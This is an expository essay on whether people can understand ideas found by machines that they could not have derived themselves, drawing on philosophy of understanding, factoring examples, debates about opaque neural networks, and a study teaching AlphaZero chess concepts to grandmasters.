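# Can humans understand machine-found ideas that they could not derive themselves?

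## What it means to understand something and to be unable to derive it

To understand something is to grasp why it is so or how its parts fit together, and philosophers generally consider this more demanding than knowing that it is so. The difference now matters in practice because computer systems produce chess strategies, experimental designs, concepts and mathematical proofs that no person had found, and people can sometimes confirm that one of these is correct before anyone can explain why. Whether they then understand it, or can only use or trust it, depends on what is meant by "understand" and on what exactly they were unable to do themselves, since "I could not have derived that" covers several different situations.

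A person can easily learn that something is so without understanding why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who learns that it is raining by opening her eyes, but may have no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. She can also learn such facts from other people, as a traveller does who hears that the next train arrives at 4:15. Understanding why something is so requires grasping the reasons well enough to explain it and to say what would change if those reasons changed. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard uses the tides to show the difference. Someone who hears from a reliable source that the moon's pull causes them can repeat the cause correctly, but one would expect her to keep asking questions until she saw how the pull and the water were connected.

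Understanding a subject, which philosophers call objectual understanding, covers a whole topic or theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* cites the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig's examples of understanding the presidency, or politics. This kind of understanding comes in degrees, which *Explicating objectual understanding* ties to how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified she is in relying on it. A driver may understand why her engine stalled this morning without understanding engines, whereas a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one. Likewise, a chess player can see why one surprising move wins without understanding the style of play it belongs to.

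Feeling that one understands something is different from understanding it. Carl Hempel, who shaped the twentieth-century philosophy of explanation, distrusted talk of understanding because a bad explanation may satisfy a questioner just as much as a good one. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt replied that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken. People with this "illusion of understanding" have the feeling without the abilities that understanding brings. To know whether a person has understood a machine's idea, we therefore have to look at what the person can do with it.

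### A worked example

Suppose someone tells a reader that 8051 = 83 × 97. She can check the claim by multiplying, and she can use it, for instance to simplify a fraction. She now knows the factors, but she does not see why 8051 has them, and knowing them does not help her factor other numbers.

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalled having five minutes to factor 8051 in a high-school mathematics contest around 1960. He was sure he had time to try every divisor up to the square root, about 90. But he suspected the setters had a cleverer method in mind, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, turned to trial division too late and missed the problem. The cleverer method is to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, which is 90² − 7². A difference of two squares, u² − v², always equals (u − v)(u + v), so the factors are 90 − 7 and 90 + 7.

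A reader who has seen this much can factor 9991 alone. It is 10,000 − 9, or 100² − 3², so it equals 97 × 103. Nobody gave her that answer, and she might never have found the trick herself. Pomerance, who later invented a major factoring algorithm, did not find it in the contest. Factoring 9991 is a transfer test, a test of whether a person can correctly use an idea on cases that were not in the teaching.

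The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding-why in terms of such abilities. On her account, a person who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same when the reasons and conclusion are similar but not identical. In her example, someone accepts on another's word that giving to charity is right because we owe assistance to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. This person knows the correct reason but can do very little with it. The reader of the factoring example can do more, since she can draw the conclusion 83 × 97 from 90² − 7² and has applied the same reasoning to 9991.

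She may have understood the method, or she may only have memorised a recipe. The recipe is to take the next square above the number, subtract the number from it and, if the remainder is also a square, add and subtract the two roots. If it isn't, she moves on to the next square and tries again. Someone who has memorised these steps can factor 9991 without any idea of why they work. But if she is given 8067, which is only 16 more than 8051, the recipe has her start at 90 as before and find nothing until she reaches 1346, because 8067 is 3 × 2689 and the squares she needs are 1346² and 1343². Someone who sees why the method works can explain why the search takes so long. The number u lies halfway between the two factors and v is half the distance between them, so the search is short when the factors are close together and very long when they are far apart. Someone who knew this would have tried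 dividing by 3 first. Pomerance notes that every odd composite number is a difference of two squares, but that the method is quick only for numbers with a divisor close to the square root, which are rare.

The recipe is useful because it gives correct answers over a certain range, but its user doesn't understand it well enough to have any sense of where that range ends. This gap between usefulness and understanding matters a good deal for machine-found ideas, since a person can benefit from a machine's advice while it works and be unable to tell when it will stop working.

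De Regt offers a standard for whole theories. In its original form, which he developed with the physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks, a scientific theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. A phenomenon can then be understood if someone has an intelligible theory of it. On the podcast Brain Inspired, in *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), de Regt traced the idea to a remark in Werner Heisenberg's paper on the uncertainty relations, and to the quarrel over quantum theory in the 1920s. Erwin Schrödinger held that people could understand nature only through theories they could visualise, and he found Heisenberg's abstract matrices unintelligible. De Regt instead asks what a given group of scientists, with the skills they have, can do with a theory. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific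 Understanding*, therefore allow that a theory can become intelligible over time.

The criterion also applies reasonably well to the identity behind the factoring trick, though that identity is hardly a scientific theory. Someone who grasps the idea can see without calculating that the factors of 9991 must lie at equal distances on either side of 100, and that the method will work poorly on a large number with one tiny factor.

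In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the reviewer of de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) notes that the criterion states only a sufficient condition, so theories may be intelligible in other ways too. A more serious objection in the same review is that de Regt asks too little of the explanation itself. He requires it to rest on an intelligible theory, fit the data and be consistent, and a just-so story seems able to meet all three requirements. People who study a machine's output run this risk. They may devise an account of why a strategy works that fits every example they have looked at but has nothing to do with the real reason. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) nevertheless uses de Regt and Dieks's criteria to judge what AI contributes to science, and these criteria have the advantage that an observer can apply them.

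Philosophers still disagree about whether these abilities make understanding a kind of know-how, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, reports considerable agreement that understanding-why includes being able to construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions, but she denies that this makes it know-how. In her view, ordinary knowledge involves the same cognitive abilities. The dispute matters little for testing people, because both sides would look for the same performances.

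### Three ways of being unable to derive an idea

A person who says she could not have derived an idea may mean only that she could not have found it, that is, arrived at it without seeing it first. This is the mildest form of being unable to derive something, and it depends heavily on circumstances. Pomerance failed to find the difference of squares in the few minutes he had, but with an afternoon he might have succeeded. Educated people understand a great many ideas that they would never have come up with, so being unable to find an idea is a poor reason to suppose that one cannot understand it once it is presented. Philosophers dispute, however, whether a teacher can give a learner understanding or can only put the learner in a position to reach it.

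A person may be able to follow an argument but not rebuild it. Following means checking each step. Rebuilding means producing the argument again by one's own reasoning after seeing it. Pomerance's article gives a good example, a factoring method that Maurice Kraitchik introduced in the 1920s. To factor 2041, the method starts at 46, the first whole number whose square exceeds 2041, and lists x² − 2041 for x = 46, 47, 48 and so on. The first six values are 75, 168, 263, 360, 459 and 560. None is a square, so no single value gives the factors directly. But the product of 75, 168, 360 and 560 is a square, and this leads to two numbers, 311 and 1416, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by 2041. Their difference is 1105, and the greatest common factor of 1105 and 2041 is 13, so 2041 = 13 × 157.

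A patient reader with a calculator can confirm every one of these statements. She may still be unable to reproduce the argument without the page, because she has no idea what would lead anyone to pick those four numbers. Pomerance is reminded of a cartoon in which a scientist points to the delicate place in a derivation and says that a miracle occurs there. John Brillhart and Michael Morrison later found a systematic way to choose the numbers. A number is a square exactly when each of its prime factors occurs an even number of times, so one can record which primes occur an odd number of times in each number on the list, then look for a set whose product contains every prime an even number of times. Finding the set is a routine problem in linear algebra. The original steps were correct and complete, but the reader lacked the reason for taking them. Once she has it, she can rebuild the argument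 for 2041 and try it on other numbers.

In the most severe case, a person cannot even follow the reasoning. The number field sieve, the method used to factor a 130-digit number in 1996, draws on algebraic number theory, so someone who knows only school algebra cannot check its steps. She can still confirm the answer by multiplying the two factors together. Factoring is unusual in this respect. A reader who cannot follow a proof has no such simple way to confirm its conclusion and must rely on other people or software to check it.

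People can fail to follow a system or argument for different reasons. They may lack concepts that they could learn, or each step may be easy but there may be too many steps for one lifetime. The system or argument may also be opaque, meaning that a person cannot survey or interpret its relevant steps, and then more schooling may not help. *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) describes a puzzle about AI: its algorithms are opaque to the human mind, yet scientists seem able to use them to produce new understanding. A few philosophers suspect a worse obstacle than opacity, called cognitive closure, the supposed condition of a mind that can never form the concepts needed to grasp some truth.

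Whether humans can understand an idea they could not derive depends on what they are unable to do. A person who merely could not have found the idea can often understand it, as with the factoring trick. If she can follow the argument but cannot rebuild it, she has good grounds for believing the result and perhaps some scattered reasons, but she falls short on Hills's later abilities until somebody supplies what Brillhart and Morrison supplied. If she cannot follow the argument at all, she may know that the result is true and use it, but she does not yet understand why it holds. A simpler argument for the same result could change that.

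### How one can test for understanding

Researchers, teachers and mathematicians mostly use four tests to judge whether someone has understood a machine's idea. Performance on new items is the easiest to score, and it doesn't require the learner to be articulate. If the items are too similar to those used in teaching, a learner can solve them by following a recipe, as with 9991, but if they are too different, the learner may fail because they lack some other skill. Practice alone can also raise scores, so a fair trial needs a comparison group that had the practice without the teaching.

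Asking people to explain an idea in their own words exposes those who have only a recipe, especially if the examiner also asks what would happen if some factor were different. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) treats success with such what-if questions as a key indicator of scientific understanding. But fluent speakers can paraphrase explanations they cannot apply, and the test underrates people who can do more than they can explain. Stuart mentions experts who can spot tumours in x-rays although they may not grasp the finer points of any method for it, and a four-year study of ecologists in which epistemic skills often developed before anyone had made the corresponding methods explicit. He counts such skill as pragmatic understanding if the person acquired it through praiseworthy effort. Pragmatic understanding is different from understanding-why,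 and a good score on new items does not show which of the two a person has.

Rebuilding an argument is harder to fake than following one, because the learner has to supply the order of the steps and the reason for each. Someone with a good memory can still fake it, so a tester can change a detail, such as replacing 2041 with another number, and ask for the argument again. Rebuilding can also be too strict a test, because a person may see clearly why a result holds and still get lost in a long calculation.

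The most demanding test is extension, which means using the idea to solve a new kind of problem. In the seventeenth century, Fermat factored numbers by writing them as a difference of two squares, u² − v². Kraitchik extended this method by requiring only that u² − v² be a multiple of the number being factored, and most modern factoring algorithms are based on that change. His idea had roots in the work of Gauss and Paul Seelhoff, but it did not become widely known until the 1920s. The mathematicians who used Fermat's method in the meantime still understood it, so failing to extend an idea is only weak evidence that someone who passes the other tests doesn't understand it.

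## Whether understanding can be given to someone who could not have found it

Most people who can factor a number by writing it as a difference of squares learned the trick from somebody else. Philosophers agree that people can gain knowledge from a reliable speaker, but disagree about whether they can gain understanding the same way. The answer matters for machine-found ideas because a person who could not have found an idea has to be shown it.

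### Being told why

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks nobody can directly give another person understanding. Even a good teacher can only recreate the conditions that produce it and hope the student acquires it. According to Stuart, she refers back to Plato, who connected understanding with learning an art or skill, which people do not acquire just by believing what they hear.

Pritchard reaches a similar conclusion using a house fire. A father tells his young son that faulty wiring burned down their house. The boy has now learned the correct cause from a trustworthy source, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he couldn't say whether the house would have survived if the power had been off. Hills would say that he lacks the necessary abilities. He can accept his father's statement, but he can't explain the fire in his own words or say anything about a similar one, and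 more evidence that the statement is true would not help him.

Kenneth Boyd replies that understanding is sometimes easy to pass on. Suppose a passenger asks why her train is late and is told that a tree has fallen across the line. She understands at once, because she already knows that a fallen tree can block a train, and she can add that the train would have been on time if the tree had fallen the other way. Boyd allows that what is easy depends on the hearer, since "faulty wiring" may be enough of an explanation for an electrician.

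Federica Malfatti emphasises the speaker's choice of what to say, since some pieces of information improve a hearer's understanding much more than others. She also argues that a speaker can produce understanding in a hearer without having any herself, so long as a theory or another representation conveys the content. For example, someone could read a derivation aloud without following any of it, and the listener might still see why the result holds.

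Much of this disagreement is about what counts as passing something on. Zagzebski can accept the case of the late train and say that the passenger did the grasping herself. But a hearer contributes something even when she only gains knowledge, because she has to know the language and have some idea whom to trust. She contributes more when she gains understanding, and how much more depends on what she already knows. The boy lacks a few facts about electric current and heat, which his father could also tell him. Hills is still right that the boy must then do something with those facts, and that his father can find out whether he has done so only by questioning him.

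### Calculus, and ideas without a teacher

Education provides the best evidence that people can understand what they could not have found. Very few of the people who understand calculus could have invented it. Capable mathematicians worked on areas and tangents for centuries before Newton and Leibniz found the general method, yet students now learn it in a year or two. The better students pass transfer tests. They can differentiate functions they never saw in a lesson and explain why a smooth curve is level at its highest point.

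The argument from education applies to fewer ideas than it may seem to. Students learn calculus in a different form from the one Newton and Leibniz left. George Berkeley complained in 1734 that its vanishing quantities made no sense, and the definition of a limit that students now learn dates from the nineteenth century. Generations of mathematicians made the subject learnable, and topics that could not be made learnable in this way mostly never reached a syllabus.

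The argument also assumes a teacher who understands the subject. If a pupil says you find a derivative by bringing the power down in front, her teacher can tell she has only a recipe and can ask her about 2ˣ, where it fails. With a machine-found idea, there may be nobody who can tell a good paraphrase from a bad one or knows which examples are typical.

The program that produced the idea may be no help either. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, takes his title from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner's posture. Machine learning researchers use the horse's name for programs that succeed by picking up irrelevant features of their data. Boge considers the opposite case, in which a program trained on a vast and poorly understood body of data succeeds by picking up features that do generalise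 but for which no human has a concept. In his view, such a program has no concepts itself, only internal structures that serve some of the same functions, so it would probably be unable to communicate what it had found.

Malfatti's argument offers some hope. If a speaker need not understand what she passes on, a learner can do without a teacher who understands, provided that the content includes the reasons the learner needs. Students learn calculus from textbooks, which don't understand it, but someone who did understand it wrote the textbook and chose what to include. Nobody has made that selection for a machine's output, so the reasons may be missing, as they were from the bare steps of Kraitchik's factorisation. Someone therefore has to understand a machine-found idea first, without a teacher, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Once one person understands it, the argument from education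 applies to everyone else.

### Learning about the world from an opaque model

The first person to study a machine's discovery often has little more than a trained model to work with. Most of the philosophical debate concerns deep neural networks, programs that turn inputs into outputs through many layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts the numbers in these calculations until the outputs fit a large set of examples. These networks are opaque, and it seems natural to conclude that people cannot come to understand the world through a model they do not understand.

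Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, rejects that conclusion. She begins with a much simpler model, which the economist Thomas Schelling designed to study segregated neighbourhoods. He placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours were of the other kind. He kept moving coins until none had to move. The board ended up segregated, even though a coin could stay where only about three in ten of its neighbours were of its own kind.

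Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise from fairly mild preferences, and one can learn this from it without tracing the path of any particular coin or knowing what programming language it was written in. The model doesn't show whether segregation did arise that way in any real city, and it took many years before anyone had even limited evidence that such preferences influence where people move. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject "link uncertainty", and argues that it, not opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding phenomena with neural networks.

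To support this, Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque. Deep Patient predicts a wide range of illnesses, including schizophrenia, from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its designers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients are tested is a poor guide to who is ill. The model seems partly to track doctors' decisions rather than disease. A second network identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Sullivan thinks doctors can gain real understanding from this model because extensive evidence already links the appearance of a mole to cancer. The third network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures of each person, it correctly picked which of two men was gay 91 per cent of the time, and which of two women was gay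 83 per cent of the time. Its designers hoped to support a theory about hormones before birth, but Sullivan considers the link between the model and what it predicts weakest in this case. She thinks a model provides understanding of a phenomenon once there is good evidence that the patterns it relies on are the ones at work in the world, and that until then it can only show what is possible.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that the comparison proves only half of what she needs to show. If three equally opaque models provide different amounts of understanding because the evidence behind them differs, then evidence matters, but opacity might matter too. To show that it doesn't, she would have to compare models that have equally good evidence behind them but differ in opacity.

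Räz and Beisbart also think Schelling's board is a poor analogy. Schelling wrote the rule himself and could reason about its effects, but nobody can state the rule that a network has acquired in training. One of their examples is a medical model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted well overall but made dangerous mistakes about some patients. Records of pneumonia cases suggested that asthma lowers the risk of dying, because hospitals had given asthmatic patients more intensive care. Readable rules trained on the records exposed the error, and the doctors could not rule out that a more accurate but opaque network had learned the same thing. Sullivan could call this link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart answer that finding out which features a network uses and how it combines them is the same as coming to understand the network, so the two problems cannot be separated. They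 accept that opaque models can improve people's understanding of a subject, but for understanding-why they require something close to a correct explanation of what actually happens.

Their objection seems especially strong for ideas that no person had before. People already understood the dermatology behind the melanoma network. When a network finds a pattern unknown to anyone, researchers have no such background knowledge and must collect the evidence themselves. They can hardly design a trial to test a pattern if they cannot say what it is.

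Boge had earlier distinguished two dimensions of opacity: how a network changes in response to data during training, and what it has learned as a result. A researcher may know the training procedure well and still not know what the network learned. This second kind of opacity is the more serious one for machine-found ideas, because it hides the idea itself. Boge thinks understanding can improve only if scientists know what the inputs and outputs mean, establish what the network represents, and connect this to the underlying mechanisms.

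In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart gives a fuller account of what understanding requires. To understand why something happens, a scientist must have an explanation that is at least largely correct, accept it, have good reason to accept it, and be able to reason with it. Beisbart asks whether someone who merely trains a network and reads off its prediction meets these conditions. One of his examples is a set of networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their designers used hardly any meteorology to build them.

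He rewrites such a forecast as an argument. Its premises are that the input describes the present weather correctly, and that the weather behaves in such a way that the network's function leads from correct inputs to correct outputs. Its conclusion is that the weather will be as the output describes. The argument may be sound, but it explains nothing as it stands because it mentions no law, cause or mechanism. A conventional weather simulation is different because its programmers built in the equations of fluid motion. The network may also contain an explanation somewhere in its numbers, but scientists usually cannot tell. Even if they have grounds to think it does, they are like someone who doesn't know where the party is but trusts that Berta does.

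Practice does not solve this problem. A forecaster who has run the network thousands of times may learn to anticipate its predictions, and Beisbart allows that she then has some understanding of the subject. She still cannot say why a particular storm will come. Another network recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the movements of the planets. Beisbart considers this a significant achievement but denies that the network supplied an explanation from scratch. He describes the result as "explanation in, explanation out" because the network's designers had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into it.

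He is more hopeful about what people can learn by running a model many times with different inputs. Researchers ran one model of global temperature with and without the human contribution to warming, and it reproduced the observed rise only when they included that contribution. This helps to identify a cause without anyone having to look inside the model. But the method is reliable only if changing one input doesn't affect the other causes, which researchers have to know already, and it doesn't show how the cause produces the effect. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, sees the same gap as the central problem. In her view, a machine-learning model is already grounded in data, but scientists don't know the causal mechanism behind the dependencies it has found. She calls this obstacle "mechanism uncertainty".

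### Skill without an explanation

Stuart thinks this debate has focused too narrowly on explanation. He defines pragmatic understanding as earned skill in manipulating a system to achieve one's goals. Good eyesight is useful but doesn't count, because people don't earn it, and for a similar reason Stuart denies that current AI systems have pragmatic understanding of anything. But a scientist who learns to use such a system well can gain understanding of the tool and, indirectly, of whatever she investigates with it.

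These standards lead to different conclusions about Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. According to Boge, the second version was as accurate as laboratory measurement in two thirds of the test cases in a 2020 competition. He quotes a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, who said that AlphaFold had improved people's ability to predict structures but had not directly increased their understanding of how sequence relates to structure. Stuart, however, holds that any laboratory that uses AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding, spread across its scientists and their instruments.

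Both can be right because they mean different kinds of understanding. The phrase "any laboratory" still seems too generous by Stuart's own standard. A biologist who submits a sequence and copies down the result has learned very little that deserves credit, much less than one who knows which kinds of protein AlphaFold handles badly and how to check a doubtful prediction.

Pragmatic understanding also doesn't require a correct theory. Stuart allows that the chemists who skilfully measured the products of combustion had it, even if they thought they were studying phlogiston, which does not exist. Pragmatic understanding is plausibly what people often gain first from a machine-found idea. They learn what they can do with it, but may be quite wrong about why it works. Stuart argues that such skills are often necessary for the other kinds of understanding, because grasping an explanation partly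 means being skilled in using it. If so, someone who has learned to work with an unexplained idea may be better able to explain it later.

### Why the feeling of understanding is a poor guide

People who use an idea successfully can easily believe that they also know why it works. Keil and Leonid Rozenblit measured this mistake with everyday objects in experiments they published in 2002. They first taught participants to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow and detailed explanations. Participants then rated how well they understood a long list of devices and natural phenomena. For a few of the devices, such as a zip, a cylinder lock or a helicopter, they wrote out step by step how the device works and rated their understanding again. They then answered a question that required a real grasp of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering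 to flying forward, and gave another rating.

Graduate students at Yale and undergraduates both rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain it. Their ratings rose again after they read an expert's explanation, so they had not simply lost confidence in general. Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as baking, probably because people can notice that they have forgotten a capital, whereas a vague sense of how a lock works feels complete until someone asks for the details.

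Overconfidence was greatest for devices with many visible parts. People apparently mistake what they can see in a device for knowledge they already hold. Tools meant to make neural networks intelligible could well encourage the same error. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer, and looks like a view of how the network works. When Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled what a network had learned, some widely used saliency methods still produced similar pictures.

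People also feel that they understand something better when they believe experts understand it. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described invented discoveries to participants, such as a rock that glows. Those told that scientists had explained the phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher than those told that scientists had not, although neither group learned how it worked. The effect disappeared when the explanation was said to be secret. A researcher with access to a capable AI system may make the same mistake, and there may be no expert who understands the matter.

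The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued in 2024 that AI could spread such illusions through science as a whole, leaving scientists producing more but understanding less. They identified four roles that scientists hope AI will fill: surveying the literature and suggesting hypotheses, supplying artificial data where real data are hard to collect, analysing data too large or complex for people, and judging the merit of other scientists' work. In each role, they warn, researchers may come to treat AI as a trusted member of the scientific community and mistake its competence for their own understanding. They also describe two illusions that affect whole fields. Scientists may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, and they may think these tools are objective, although the tools reflect the viewpoints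 in their data and their designers' choices.

One reply is that scientists have always depended on things they don't understand. A biologist rarely knows the physics of her microscope in detail, and nobody checks every result she cites. But somebody understands the microscope and can say when it will mislead, which is not always true of a neural network. The evidence is also indirect. Rozenblit and Keil asked people about zips and helicopters, and Sloman and Rabb asked about made-up discoveries. Messeri and Crockett infer from such experiments what AI may do to working scientists. This is a reasonable warning, but it does not measure how often the problem occurs.

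What scientists do with a machine's output also matters. Beisbart notes that neural networks are uncontroversially useful for discovery, because scientists can justify a hypothesis by other means, wherever it came from. A chemist can test a network's candidate drug in the laboratory without believing that she understands the network. On Sullivan's account, such tests reduce link uncertainty. The illusion of understanding becomes a danger when the tests succeed and the chemist concludes that she now knows why the drug works. Stuart can credit her with pragmatic understanding, but her skill in finding drugs that work may lead her to think she could explain why they work. Rozenblit and Keil's participants mostly discovered their mistake when they had to write the explanation down.

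## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Chess is a good test of whether people can learn a machine's idea that no teacher understands. Programs have outplayed the best humans since the late 1990s, players have centuries of written knowledge to compare a new idea with, and an examiner can mark a move right or wrong. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero, kept those that seemed to be missing from human games, and tried to teach them to four of the strongest players in the world.

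DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, then explores possible continuations, uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and chooses the most promising continuation.

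### Human concepts in the network

Researchers had already looked in AlphaZero for concepts that chess players use. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tried to predict concepts, such as whether a side still has both bishops, from a weighted sum of the activations, a technique called linear probing. If the predictions are accurate on positions that weren't used to choose the weights, the activations contain that information in a simple form.

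The probes detected many human concepts in AlphaZero. Most were hard to detect until about 32,000 steps into training, after which the probes quickly improved. But the match with human ideas was incomplete. Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, gives each position a score for threats. As AlphaZero became stronger, its activations matched those scores more closely at first and less closely later. This suggests that AlphaZero had begun to use some other concept, but the probes could not identify it because they can detect only concepts that people have already defined.

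### How a concept becomes a direction

Schut and colleagues needed a method that didn't start from a human definition. They describe a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent it as a vector v, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. If we treat the activations as coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions, the vector is a direction in that space, and positions with higher scores lie further along it.

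To find such a direction, they used AlphaZero's own preferences. From a given starting position, the search produces the line of play that AlphaZero would choose and also inferior lines that it considered and rejected. Let z⁺ₜ stand for the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for the activations after t moves of an inferior one. The task is to

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T,

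where T is the length of the line. The condition requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the inferior one at every step. Minimising the sum of the weights' sizes makes most of them zero, so the vector is "sparse" and depends on relatively few activations. This is a convex optimisation problem, which means that a computer cannot get stuck on a solution that is merely better than its neighbours. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition, so to get anything useful one has to require the chosen line to win by some margin.

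Suppose, for example, that a network has only three activations. They are (3, 1, 2) after one move of the chosen line and (1, 1, 2) after one move of the inferior line. After two moves they are (4, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 3). If the chosen line must score at least 1 higher each time, the smallest weight vector is v = (½, 0, 0). The chosen line then scores 1 higher after the first move and 1½ higher after the second. The other two activations get no weight because the first is enough to separate the lines. The layer where Schut and colleagues did much of their work has 16,384 activations.

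When a plan worked by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since it might have chosen between them arbitrarily. They also compared the chosen line with inferior lines that branched off a move or more later, which left fewer vectors that could satisfy all the conditions.

The starting positions came from AlphaZero's games. To avoid elementary ideas, Schut and colleagues kept only positions where two late versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, so the stronger one should score about 61 per cent against the other.

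### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

This procedure produces many vectors. Some represent concepts that players already know, and others fit only the position they came from, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

The first tests whether another program can learn the concept. They collected further positions in which the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from an inferior one. They called these positions prototypes and randomly divided them into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the finished program's first choice on fewer than one in five of the test positions. It therefore knew a good deal about chess but apparently not this concept. Training adjusted the student's move probabilities until they were close to the teacher's on the training positions. The score afterwards was

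agreement = test positions where student and teacher prefer the same move ÷ all test positions.

Since the student might improve just by copying a stronger player, the researchers trained another copy of it on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The students that learned from prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they did as well on the concept's positions as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

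The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and worked out which directions the activations covered in each case. In one late layer, 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions, whereas the same number from human games covered 7,857. They then tried to reconstruct each concept vector from a limited number of directions of each kind:

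novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero directions.

Combining north and east can never produce a vector that points partly upwards, and the error is the missing upward part. A concept passed if its error was smaller with AlphaZero's directions than with those from human games, whatever the number of directions used. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had survived the first, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

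However, the novelty score is based on games, and grandmasters may know ideas that they seldom play, for example because they consider them too risky. Schut and colleagues accept that almost any complex concept will be related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material for a long-term advantage, but think it can still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces.

### The grandmaster study

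*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held some kind of world championship title. The journal version identifies the players only by number.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they saw four positions for each concept, chose a move and wrote down their thoughts. In the second, they saw the same positions again with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried new positions for the same concepts. Because the players had limited time, Schut and colleagues fixed in advance how long they could spend learning the concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which positions belonged together, so they had to learn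 from the examples alone.

| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players solved more puzzles after the teaching, although the fourth solved only one more. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

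The players liked the ideas but found them hard. They called them "clever" and "very nice", and one player described a move as "something new". One said it was not easy to understand what to do in a position, and another, after seeing a solution, called it a nice idea that is hard to spot.

### One position worked through

In one of the puzzles, White is about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which develops a piece and helps control the centre, as chess books recommend. AlphaZero moved it to g5. Black then pushes a pawn from h7 to h6 to drive the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3. This reaches the same position as the grandmaster's move, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

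The difference matters three moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black moves the other knight to g4, exposing the queen to attack by a bishop. White takes the knight instead of moving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

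Understanding-why would require more here than remembering that the bishop goes to g5. The player would also have to be able to say that the sacrifice works because of the pawn on h6, and that White should not try it without that pawn.

There is also a sound and fairly ordinary reason to play AlphaZero's move. Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's post about the preprint, points out that after the natural bishop move, Black can exchange knights, move the other knight to h5 and get a good position by advancing the f-pawn. With the pawn already on h6, that advance is weaker. So a player could choose AlphaZero's move without thinking of the queen sacrifice.

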